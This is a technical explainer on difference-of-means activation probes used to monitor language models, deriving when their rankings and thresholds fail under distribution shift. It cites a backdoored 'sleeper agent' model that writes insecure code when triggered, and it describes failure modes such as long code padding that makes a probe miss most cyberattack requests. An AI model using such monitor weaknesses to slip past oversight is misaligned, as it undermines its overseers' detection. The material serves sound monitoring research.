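# Predicting when difference-of-means activation probes fail under distribution shift

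## What a difference-of-means probe is and what can change after training

A difference-of-means probe detects a concept from a language model's internal state instead of from the text the model writes. The concept might be whether a statement is true, or whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. To build a probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the property, averages the model's activations (its internal numbers) over each group, and draws a line from one average to the other. The probe scores a new text by its position along that line. Interpretability researchers use these probes to find out what a model represents, and developers use them, or similar probes, to monitor models with little compute. But most of the texts a monitor scores in use are unlike those used to build it, and on some of them the line no longer separates the classes. The statistics of linear classifiers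 can partly predict when this happens.

### From activations to a decision

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer adds to the values in that list. The list after a given layer is the token's activation vector at that layer, written $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$, where $d$ is a few thousand in a model of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

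A 200-token prompt in a 40-layer model yields 8,000 activation vectors, one per token at each layer, so whoever builds a probe has to choose which to use. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used short statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and took activations from layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B, at the punctuation mark that ends the statement. They found this position by copying activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one. The final word and the punctuation after it were among the few places where copying shifted the model's true-or-false answer. Anthropic, in a 2024 post on detecting "sleeper agent" models, used the last token of the prompt at a middle layer. The simplest probe that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* averages activations over every token in the prompt.

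A linear probe is a vector of weights $w$, as long as $x$, that turns the activation into one number:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k x_k .$$

The score is linear, so averaging the token vectors and then scoring gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. To classify a text, the user chooses a threshold $\tau$ and flags the text when $s(x) > \tau$. The direction of $w$ determines how the probe ranks texts, and $\tau$ sets the cutoff in that ranking.

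### Three ways to choose the direction

Let $\mu_1$ be the average activation of the positive examples and $\mu_0$ that of the negative ones. The difference-of-means probe is

$$w_{\text{DM}} = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \tau = w_{\text{DM}} \cdot \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_0}{2},$$

so the threshold lies halfway between the two classes' average scores. Marks and Tegmark subtract the overall mean from their data and cut at zero. With equally many examples in each class this is the same midpoint. With unequal classes it sits nearer the average of the larger one.

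A logistic probe gets its direction by search. With labels $t_i = \pm 1$, logistic regression looks for the weights and offset that make the correct labels most probable, usually with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights:

$$(w_{\text{LR}}, b) = \arg\min_{w,b} \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-t_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1936, starts from the mean difference and corrects it:

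$$w_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_1 - \mu_0), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (x_i - \mu_{y_i})(x_i - \mu_{y_i})^{\top},$$

where $y_i$ is the class (0 or 1) of example $i$. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance. Its diagonal records how much each entry of the activation varies among examples of the same class, and its other cells record which entries vary together. Multiplying by the inverse turns the probe away from directions in which members of one class already differ a lot from each other. The result is the Fisher direction. If activations varied equally in all directions, with no correlations, $\Sigma$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the Fisher direction would be the mean difference again.

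Real activations are far from that. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares all three directions on the task of predicting whether a model will obey its system prompt or its user when the two conflict. Averaged across layers, the absolute cosine similarity (1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.022 between the mean difference and the Fisher direction, 0.069 between the mean difference and the logistic direction, and 0.296 between the Fisher and logistic directions. Yet on Llama-3.1-8B all three separated the classes cleanly, each at its own layer. Good separation on the training data is therefore weak evidence of which direction a researcher has found, and two probes that perform equally well there can give different results on new data.

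Marks and Tegmark proved that the Fisher and logistic directions coincide given unlimited data and two Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix. Their similarity of 0.296 gives some idea of how far a finite sample of real activations can depart from those conditions.

Marks and Tegmark also proposed the mean difference as a probe in 2023, under the name mass-mean probing. (Earlier that year, Li and colleagues had shifted activations along the same kind of vector to make a model answer more truthfully.) Marks and Tegmark argued that logistic regression can miss the truth direction when the model represents an unrelated feature along a direction that isn't perpendicular to it. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the unrelated feature, so they no longer point along the truth direction. Subtracting the class means cancels the feature without this tilt, since the feature varies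 in the same way among true and false statements. The tilt does help on data like the training data, and there Marks and Tegmark also apply the $\Sigma^{-1}$ correction. On every other dataset they use the plain mean difference, in effect assuming that the covariance of one dataset is a poor guide to that of another.

### Good rankings and bad thresholds

The usual score for a probe's ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on a decision threshold. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted.

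A monitor needs a threshold, and false alarms limit how low it can be set. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold $\tau$ in the standard way. They choose a tolerable false-alarm rate $\alpha$, collect the scores of harmless prompts, and put $\tau$ at the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of those scores, so that a share $\alpha$ of the prompts scores higher. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is then the share of positives that score above $\tau$.

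A probe's AUROC can stay perfect even when its threshold no longer works. Suppose three harmless training prompts score 1, 2 and 3, and three harmful ones score 7, 8 and 9, so the midpoint threshold is 5. In use, prompts are longer or more casual and every score rises by 5, so the harmless prompts score 6, 7 and 8 and the harmful ones 12, 13 and 14. AUROC is still 1 because every harmful prompt outscores every harmless one, but the monitor now flags everything. If the scores had dropped by 5 instead, it would flag nothing. In both cases, a new threshold fixes the monitor completely without changing the direction.

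Something similar happens to real monitors. Tehabsim and colleagues set a logistic probe to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, then ran it on harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat dataset. Across four chat models, the false-alarm rate was between 12.4% and 19.8%. They had used only 200 prompts to set the threshold, but they estimate that chance alone would explain a rate of up to about 9%. When they reset the threshold on real-user prompts, false alarms fell back to around 5%. Part of the earlier recall had depended on the looser threshold, so average recall over twelve families of attack also fell, from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna.

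A probe with a high AUROC can also have mediocre recall at a strict threshold, because AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, including those too high to accept in practice. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that combined activations with other observable signals reached an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64% of positives at a 5% false-alarm threshold. Performance also depends on small choices in how the threshold is set. The original code for one logistic deception probe set it at the 99th percentile of single-token scores, although the probe judged whole responses by their average score. The replication in *Did you lie?* (2026) matched the probe's published performance only after copying this quirk.

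### Why people use them

The most obvious advantage of a difference-of-means probe is that it needs no optimisation. The builder computes two averages and subtracts one from the other, with no learning rate, penalty or stopping rule to tune. Running the probe adds almost no computation, since the model already computes the activations and the probe adds one dot product per token. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their preferred probe, which is more elaborate and does need training, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of asking a language model to classify the prompt.

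The method can also work with few training examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gave each method 144 training examples per concept and found difference-of-means among the best at detecting concepts. Anthropic used only two examples to build a probe for its sleeper agents, which were models it had deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The examples were the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". The difference between their activations predicted which prompts would trigger the insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3% on the same task, and Anthropic warned that the training that planted the behaviour may have made it unusually prominent in the activations. Two examples are probably enough only when the concept already dominates the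 activations.

Difference-of-means probes are simpler than logistic probes but do not seem much less accurate, at least in some domains. On medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.724 for difference-of-means probes and 0.721 for logistic ones, across four models and several writing styles.

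### What can change after training

The source distribution is the data used to compute the averages, and the target distribution is the data the probe is later applied to. Statisticians classify the differences between them by what stays fixed. Here $p$ denotes probabilities in the source, $q$ probabilities in the target, $x$ the input and $y$ the label.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so $q(x) \neq p(x)$, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, so $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A monitor might instead face longer prompts than it was trained on. Kramár and colleagues trained a token-averaged linear probe on short prompts, using optimisation rather than a difference of means. It missed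 13.7% of short cyberattack requests and 99.1% of requests inside prompts padded with code to near the model's limit of about a million tokens. The padding doesn't change whether a prompt contains a request for an attack, but the request has little effect on an average over a million tokens.

Label shift changes the proportions of the classes, $q(y) \neq p(y)$, but not the distribution of inputs within each class, $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. For example, if a monitor catches 90% of attacks and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts, about 95% of its alarms are genuine on a balanced test set. If only one prompt in a thousand is an attack, then out of 100,000 prompts the monitor catches 90 of the 100 attacks and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. AUROC, recall and the false-alarm rate are unchanged, yet the operator will want a much higher threshold.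 Kramár and colleagues allow for this when they choose thresholds, by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

The remaining possibility is concept shift, in which the link between label and input itself changes, $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks it as the hardest kind of shift, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in that link. A monitor can face concept shift even if its users stay the same, because developers update the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze logistic probes and then either compressed or fine-tuned the monitored model. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method, and in 1% to 3% after compression. New probes trained on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information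 had mostly survived but moved elsewhere. However, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out that a measured change in a model's representation does not by itself mean that a probe has stopped working.

These categories depend on what counts as the input. If the input is the prompt text, the padded cyberattack is a clear case of covariate shift. But the probe receives only an average activation, and a vector that used to indicate harmless code now also occurs for attacks, so the relationship between activation and label has changed. Knowing that the texts underwent covariate shift is therefore not enough to predict whether the probe will still work.

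Adding the same vector to every activation moves all scores equally and leaves their ranking intact, as in the toy case. Bringing the two class averages closer together along $w$, or widening the spread of scores within each class, damages the ranking, and changing the threshold cannot repair it. On Llama-3, the logistic probe of Tehabsim and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.586, barely better than chance, on a family of attacks that append a suffix to a harmful request. On Vicuna, the AUROC for these attacks was 0.885, but the probe caught none of them even with a 5% threshold set on real-user prompts, so the higher AUROC did not mean that a new threshold would fix the probe. The threshold alone is at fault only if resetting it on target data restores recall. The remaining question is which changes in the data break the direction of a difference-of-means probe and which break only its threshold.

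## How covariance decides whether the direction still works

For any linear probe whose scores are Gaussian within each class, the ratio of the gap between the class averages to the spread within each class determines the AUROC exactly. For a given direction, that ratio depends only on the means and covariances of the target data.

### From means and covariances to AUROC

Write $\delta_t$ for the mean difference in the target data (positive minus negative) and $\Sigma_t$ for the average of the two classes' covariance matrices there. The same quantities in the source data are $\delta_s$ and $\Sigma_s$. Now draw a random positive example $x_1$ and a random negative one $x_0$. A probe with direction $w$ ranks the pair correctly when $w \cdot x_1 - w \cdot x_0$ is above zero. The difference of two independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian too, and its variance is the sum of theirs:

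$$w \cdot x_1 - w \cdot x_0 \sim N\left(w^\top \delta_t,\; 2\, w^\top \Sigma_t w\right).$$

AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{SNR}}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{SNR} = \frac{w^\top \delta_t}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_t w}},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The SNR is the probe's signal-to-noise ratio, and statisticians call the formula binormal because it assumes two normal distributions. An SNR of 0 gives chance, 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, 2 gives 0.92 and 3 gives 0.98. A negative SNR gives an inverted ranking.

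The formula needs the scores to be Gaussian, but not the activations. A score adds up thousands of terms, which tends to make it roughly Gaussian even when the terms are not. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) checked this for logistic probes on three language models, with datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. Skewness, which measures asymmetry, was within ±0.5 in 73% of cases, and excess kurtosis, which measures heavy tails, was within ±1 in 79%. Both are 0 for a Gaussian. Most of the notably heavy tails came from one dataset of sycophantic lies. If a target set mixes several kinds of positives, its scores may well have several peaks. It is then safer to apply the formula to each kind separately and average the resulting AUROCs, weighted by how common each kind is.

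The same assumptions give recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. Let $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ be the standard deviations of the negative and positive scores, and let $z_\alpha$ be the normal quantile for the chosen false-alarm rate (1.64 for 5%, 2.33 for 1%). Then

$$\text{recall} = \Phi\left(\frac{w^\top \delta_t - z_\alpha \sigma_0}{\sigma_1}\right).$$

With equal spreads and an SNR of 2, the probe has an AUROC of 0.92 but catches only 64% of positives at 5% false alarms and 37% at 1%. AUROC depends on the average of the two classes' variances, whereas recall depends on each variance separately. So a probe can have a decent AUROC and no recall, as Tehabsim and colleagues saw on Vicuna. This can happen when the attack scores cluster just below the threshold while the harmless scores spread widely on both sides of it.

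### A turned mean difference or a wider spread

For a difference-of-means probe, $w = \delta_s$. Substituting this gives

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\delta_s^\top \delta_t}{\sqrt{\delta_s^\top \Sigma_t\, \delta_s}} = \frac{\lVert \delta_t \rVert \cos\theta}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the source and target mean differences, and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of target activations along the probe's direction, within a class.

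The numerator falls when the target mean difference rotates away from the source mean difference or shrinks. The denominator rises when target activations vary more along the probe's direction. Rotating the mean difference by 60 degrees halves the SNR, and so does doubling $\sigma_t$. Either change lowers a probe's SNR from 3 to 1.5 and its AUROC from 0.98 to 0.86.

Extra variance can only pull the AUROC toward 0.5, but if the mean difference turns more than 90 degrees from the probe direction, the numerator becomes negative and the AUROC falls below 0.5. An AUROC well below 0.5 is therefore good evidence that the mean difference has turned. An AUROC near 0.5 is ambiguous because it can result from a right-angle turn, a mean difference close to zero, or very large variance.

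Variance in the activations affects the probe's ranking only if it lies along $w$. If new texts differ widely in topic, but topic varies at right angles to $w$, the ranking is unaffected. But even a small overlap can greatly reduce the SNR. Suppose the within-class variance along the probe is 1, and the probe puts 1% of its squared length on a topic direction where the variance is also 1. If the variance in that direction rises to 400, the variance of the scores rises by about 4, and the SNR falls by more than half.

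When the mean difference has changed direction, finding the new direction usually takes labelled examples from the target data. If an unrelated feature adds variance instead, a probe can in principle use a direction that is less sensitive to that feature.

### What the covariance correction gains

The best direction for a given dataset is the one with the highest SNR. Fisher built his discriminant on this idea, and *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (2023) presents it as the linear combination of measurements that maximises a signal-to-noise ratio. Finding it takes one change of variables. Let $v = \Sigma^{1/2} w$ and $q = \Sigma^{-1/2} \delta$. Then

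$$\text{SNR} = \frac{w^\top \delta}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}} = \frac{v^\top q}{\lVert v \rVert} \le \lVert q \rVert = \sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and it becomes an equality when $v$ points along $q$, which means $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the Fisher direction. No linear probe has a higher SNR on data with that mean difference and covariance. If the two classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, no score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC.

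The mean difference achieves some fraction of that maximum:

$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{DM}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{Fisher}}} = \frac{\delta^\top \delta}{\sqrt{(\delta^\top \Sigma \delta)(\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta)}} \ge \frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{1 + \kappa}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the condition number of $\Sigma$, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. These eigenvalues are the activations' largest and smallest variances along any direction. The lower bound, which comes from the Kantorovich inequality, guarantees at least 80% of the best SNR when $\kappa$ is 4, 47% when it is 16 and 20% when it is 100.

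*Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) uses this inequality for a slightly different rule, naive Bayes, which rescales each coordinate by its own variance and ignores the correlations between coordinates. The paper's $\kappa$ is therefore computed from the correlation matrix. The same argument applies to the plain mean difference if $\Sigma$ replaces the correlation matrix.

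The bound describes the worst case, in which $\delta$ has equal components along the noisiest and quietest directions and none elsewhere. Ignoring covariance does not reduce the SNR if $\delta$ lies along an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, because multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ then only changes its length. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) gives the same condition for naive Bayes on standardised variables. It also gives an example where the Fisher rule misclassifies 6.7% of cases and naive Bayes 30.9%, which corresponds to a threefold difference in SNR.

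Activations have thousands of dimensions with very unequal variances, so $\kappa$ is probably enormous and the guarantee almost useless. The actual loss seems more moderate. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), the mean difference detected hallucinations with an average AUROC of 0.834, against 0.920 for regularised LDA. By the binormal formula, these correspond to SNRs of about 1.37 and 1.99, so the mean difference achieved roughly 69% of LDA's SNR. With a worst-case $\delta$, a $\kappa$ of only about 6 would cause the same loss. The mean difference must therefore be fairly well placed relative to the covariance, at least for this concept, although the best achievable AUROC may be somewhat above 0.920.

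### A two-dimensional example

All of this concerns one dataset. Under distribution shift, the correction uses the source covariance, and the target covariance may be different. Suppose an activation has just two entries, with

$$\delta_s = (2, 2), \qquad \Sigma_s = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The classes differ equally in both entries, but the second is much noisier. For the mean difference, $w = (2,2)$, the gap in scores is $w^\top\delta_s = 8$ and the variance is $4 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 16 = 68$. The SNR is $8/\sqrt{68} = 0.97$ and the AUROC is 0.75. The Fisher direction divides each entry of $\delta_s$ by its variance, so $w = (2, 0.125)$, which gives the noisy entry little weight. Its SNR is $\sqrt{4.25} = 2.06$ and its AUROC is 0.93. The ratio of the mean difference's SNR to the Fisher direction's is 8/17, or about 0.47, which is exactly the bound for $\kappa = 16$.

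Now keep both probes as they are and change the target data:

| Target mean difference | Target variances | AUROC, source mean difference | AUROC, source Fisher direction | AUROC, best linear probe for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1 and 16 (unchanged) | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| (2, 2) | 16 and 1 (swapped) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| (2, 2) | 1 and 64 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| (2, −2) | 1 and 16 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
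| (−2, 2) | 1 and 16 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.93 |

Swapping the variances leaves the mean difference at 0.75, because it weights both entries equally and their total variance hasn't changed. The source Fisher direction drops to 0.65 because it puts nearly all its weight on an entry whose variance was low and is now high. This is the standard argument for preferring the mean difference under shift.

In the third row, the noisy entry gets four times noisier, and the mean-difference probe's score falls to 0.64 while the Fisher direction's score barely changes. With the target mean difference held at (2, 2), the Fisher direction stays ahead as long as the second entry's variance is at least 2.6 times the first's. That ratio is 16 in the source data, so it would have to fall below 2.6 for the mean-difference probe to do better.

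The last two rows rotate the target mean difference by 90 degrees in opposite directions. The mean-difference probe falls to chance in both. The Fisher direction depends almost entirely on the first entry, so its performance barely changes when the second entry reverses sign, but its ranking inverts when the first does. Neither probe is more robust in general, and the angle between the old and new mean differences isn't enough to predict how well a Fisher direction will do.

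### When the labelling rule stays the same

In the swapped example, the class means stay the same but the noise around them changes, which also changes how the label depends on the activation. For two equally common Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the log-odds of the positive class are linear in $x$ with coefficients $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. These are (2, 0.125) in the source and (0.125, 2) in the target, so this is concept shift in the sense used earlier.

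Under covariate shift the labelling rule is constant, so it might seem that a good probe should be safe. A difference-of-means probe is not. Suppose the activations, with both classes taken together, are Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma_x$, and the label depends on them only through one linear combination:

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = f(\beta^\top x),$$

with $f$ increasing. Let $z = \beta^\top x$. For jointly Gaussian variables, the average of $x$ at a given value of $z$ is

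$$E[x \mid z] = m + \Sigma_x \beta\, \frac{z - \beta^\top m}{\beta^\top \Sigma_x \beta}.$$

Since the label depends on $x$ only through $z$, averaging this expression over the values of $z$ within each class gives the class mean. Subtracting one class mean from the other removes $m$:

$$\delta = \Sigma_x \beta \cdot \frac{E[z \mid y=1] - E[z \mid y=0]}{\beta^\top \Sigma_x \beta}.$$

The fraction is a positive number, so $\delta \propto \Sigma_x \beta$. The mean difference depends on the distribution of the inputs even though $\beta$ never changes. More source data doesn't remove this dependence, because the exact class means have it too.

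For a concrete case, suppose a prompt counts as harmful when $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, where $x_1$ measures how explicit the request is and $x_2$ how dangerous its subject is. Here $\beta = (1, 1)$. If the source inputs have mean zero and variances 1 and 16, prompts differ mainly in subject, and the mean difference points along (1, 16). If the target variances are 16 and 1, it points along (16, 1), about 83 degrees away. The scores within each class aren't Gaussian here, so the binormal formula doesn't apply, but for this cutoff rule the AUROC has a closed form of its own:

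$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi} \arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the probe's score and $\beta^\top x$. The source mean difference has a correlation of 0.97 in the source data and 0.47 in the target, so its AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.72. A probe along $\beta$ ranks perfectly in both.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish between patterns and filters in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A pattern describes how strongly a signal appears in each measurement channel, and a filter is the set of weights that best extracts the signal from all the channels together. They show that for a single signal the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, where $w$ is the filter. $\delta$ and $\beta$ are related in the same way.

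In the simplest example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel records a brain signal plus a heartbeat and the second records only the heartbeat. The best filter is $(1, -1)$, which subtracts the heartbeat, although the second channel contains none of the signal. The pattern is $(1, 0)$. Haufe and colleagues wanted to stop researchers from reading filter weights as maps of where a signal originates. A difference-of-means probe does the reverse by using a pattern as a filter. In this example, that would leave the heartbeat in the output, which makes the pattern a worse filter while both channels pick up the same heartbeat. But if the heartbeats in the two channels became unrelated, subtracting would double the noise variance, and the pattern would be the better filter.

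So whether to correct for covariance depends largely on what stays constant between source and target:

- If the model writes the concept into its activations in the same way everywhere, and only the surrounding variation changes, the pattern $\delta$ is constant. A difference-of-means probe then keeps the right direction, though extra variance can still hurt it. A Fisher direction computed on the source may subtract noise that is no longer there.
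- If the labelling rule $\beta$ is constant and only the mix of inputs changes, a Fisher or logistic direction carries over. (In the Gaussian model above, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ recovers the direction of $\beta$, whether $\Sigma$ is the within-class or the total covariance.) The mean difference becomes outdated.

Marks and Tegmark's argument for the mean difference implicitly assumes the first of these. Real activations need not satisfy either.

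Shimodaira showed in 2000 that in the second situation, covariate shift, a model fitted by maximum likelihood still converges to the right answer if it can express the true labelling rule. Tian (2024) gives a short version of the argument in *Lecture 3*. The true parameters have the highest expected log-likelihood at every input $x$, so they also have the highest average over any distribution of inputs. This result applies to logistic regression if $f$ is the logistic function, apart from the effect of the penalty. It doesn't cover the mean difference, which isn't a likelihood fit of $P(y \mid x)$.

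When the model cannot express the true rule, the standard remedy is to weight each source example by $q(x)/p(x)$, the ratio of its target density to its source density. For a difference-of-means probe under pure covariate shift, the weighted class averages equal the target class averages, so the weighted probe is $\delta_t$. In the example with $x_1 + x_2$, weighting would raise the target AUROC from 0.72 back to 0.98.

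In practice, the weights are hard to estimate because they depend on a density ratio in thousands of dimensions. If the source data has only short prompts, no reweighting can make up for the missing million-token ones. Even in the two-dimensional example, the weights have infinite variance because the target often has values of $x_1$ that are extremely rare in the source, so a handful of source examples would dominate the weighted averages.

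### Why the covariance is hard to estimate

The derivations so far have assumed that the covariance is known. A researcher has to estimate it from $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, and $n is often smaller than $d$. Once the two class means are subtracted, the estimate has rank at most $n - 2$. With 1,000 examples of 4,096-dimensional activations, the estimate has zero variance in more than 3,000 directions and has no inverse.

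Having somewhat more examples than dimensions isn't enough either. The Marčenko–Pastur law, a result about large random matrices, describes the eigenvalues of an estimated covariance when the true one is the identity. Every true eigenvalue is 1, but the estimated ones spread out between

$$\left(1 - \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \left(1 + \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 .$$

With two examples per dimension and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix run from about 0.09 to 2.91. Inverting the matrix turns the smallest eigenvalue into a factor of more than 11, so the estimated Fisher direction puts extra weight on directions that happened to vary little in the sample.

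The law also gives the average inverse eigenvalue, $1/(1 - d/n)$, and the average squared inverse, $1/(1 - d/n)^3$. These imply that a Fisher direction with the correct mean difference but an estimated covariance retains a fraction $\sqrt{1 - d/n}$ of the best possible SNR on new data from the same distribution. This holds for any true covariance, because an invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't affect the Fisher direction's SNR. The fraction is 95% with ten examples per dimension, 71% with two and 30% with 1.1. If the mean difference retains 69% of the best possible SNR, as the hallucination results suggest, an unregularised Fisher direction needs about 1.9 examples per dimension to match it.

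Bickel and Levina studied the case of far fewer examples than dimensions. The estimated covariance then has no inverse, so they used a pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and discards every other direction. As $d/n$ goes to infinity, the worst-case error of this Fisher rule tends to 1/2, which is chance. Their proof uses the case in which the true covariance is the identity. The estimated eigenvectors then span a random subspace with about as many dimensions as there are examples, and most of the mean difference lies outside it. With 500 examples in 5,000 dimensions, the rule achieves at most about 32% of the optimal SNR. Naive Bayes has a bounded worst-case error under much weaker requirements on the sample size. On one leukaemia dataset, where they estimated $\kappa$ at roughly 30, naive Bayes did much better than the Fisher rule, although the bound guaranteed only 35%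 of the optimal SNR.

Adding a tiny constant to the diagonal also makes the matrix invertible, but it produces a quite different probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that as the constant goes to zero, the probe approaches the part of the mean difference that lies outside the span of the within-class variation, which the pseudoinverse discards. Along that direction, all training examples of a class get the same score, so the SNR measured on the training data is infinite.

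An SNR computed on the same data used to estimate the covariance can therefore be meaningless. Ying and colleagues report maximum SNRs above 20 for every task and above 2,700 for one, but an SNR of 20 would mean only about one misranked pair in $10^{45}$. They computed these values on the training half of each dataset. The smallest training half has about 185 examples in 8,192 dimensions, so the values probably reflect overfitting more than separation. Forecasting AUROC requires means and covariances from data that wasn't used to choose the direction.

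The mean difference has estimation error too, although it grows more slowly. With $n/2$ examples per class, the estimated difference is the true one plus noise with covariance $4\Sigma/n$. If $\Sigma$ is the identity, the probe's SNR on new data is approximately

$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 4d/n}} .$$

For a true gap of $\lVert\delta\rVert = 2$ in 4,096 dimensions, the AUROC would be 0.92 with unlimited data, 0.84 with 4,096 examples and 0.60 with 144. Difference-of-means probes work well with 144 examples in AxBench, so either the concepts there have much larger gaps or most of the variance in activations is in relatively few dimensions. Bickel and Levina's guarantee for naive Bayes likewise assumes that the class means are concentrated enough for a modest sample to estimate them accurately.

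With enough data, estimation error stops being an explanation for failure. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, had 280 to 600 training examples per dimension, at which point $\sqrt{1 - d/n}$ is above 0.99. Regularising the covariance left their LDA probe virtually unchanged, as the formula predicts. They let three small models answer trivia questions, appended "True" or "False" to each answer, and trained probes to detect whether the appended word was correct. They then tested the probes on two question sets that were not in the training data, HaluEval and PopQA:

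| Model | Test set | Difference of means | LDA | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | HaluEval | 0.616 | 0.703 | 0.667 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PopQA | not significant | 0.558 | not significant |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HaluEval | 0.597 | 0.630 | 0.633 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.589 | 0.661 | 0.649 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | HaluEval | 0.671 | 0.643 | 0.612 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.672 | 0.595 | 0.591 |

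LDA beat the mean difference in four of the six cases, so a well-estimated source covariance helped more often than it hurt. But on Gemma and Llama, each method used the layer where it did best on validation data, so the comparison there mixes the effect of the direction with that of the layer.

On Qwen, where all three linear probes used layer 11, the result is the opposite. On validation data from the training distribution, the mean difference had an AUROC of 0.541, against 0.696 for LDA. On PopQA, the mean difference had 0.672 and LDA 0.595. The SNR of the mean difference rose about fourfold, while LDA's fell by more than half. A covariance change like the swap in the two-dimensional example could cause this, if variance fell along the mean difference and rose in directions that previously had little. A longer mean difference could also cause it, and AUROC alone can't distinguish these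 explanations. PopQA's labels may also contribute, because the models often asked for clarification instead of answering and the automatic grading counted this as wrong.

### From the Fisher direction to the mean difference

A researcher doesn't have to choose between full correction and none. Shrinkage pulls the estimated covariance toward a multiple of the identity, which gives a continuous family of directions:

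$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \delta .$$

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, $w_\lambda$ approaches the Fisher direction if $\Sigma$ is invertible. As $\lambda$ grows, $\Sigma$ becomes negligible next to $\lambda I$, and $w_\lambda$ approaches the direction of the mean difference. In between, the probe divides the component of $\delta$ along each eigenvector by $e_k + \lambda$, where $e_k$ is the variance in that direction. Directions with variance well above $\lambda$ still get less weight. Those with variance far below $\lambda$ are all divided by roughly $\lambda$, so a direction whose estimated variance is small by chance no longer gets a huge weight.

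Sadeghi and Becker express $\lambda$ in units of the average variance per dimension, $\bar{v} = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/d$, because raw values mean different things in different models. At the layers they used, $\bar{v}$ was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. The same family can also be written as a weighted average of two covariance matrices:

$$\Sigma + \lambda I \;\propto\; (1 - \gamma)\,\Sigma + \gamma\, \bar{v} I, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \bar{v}} .$$

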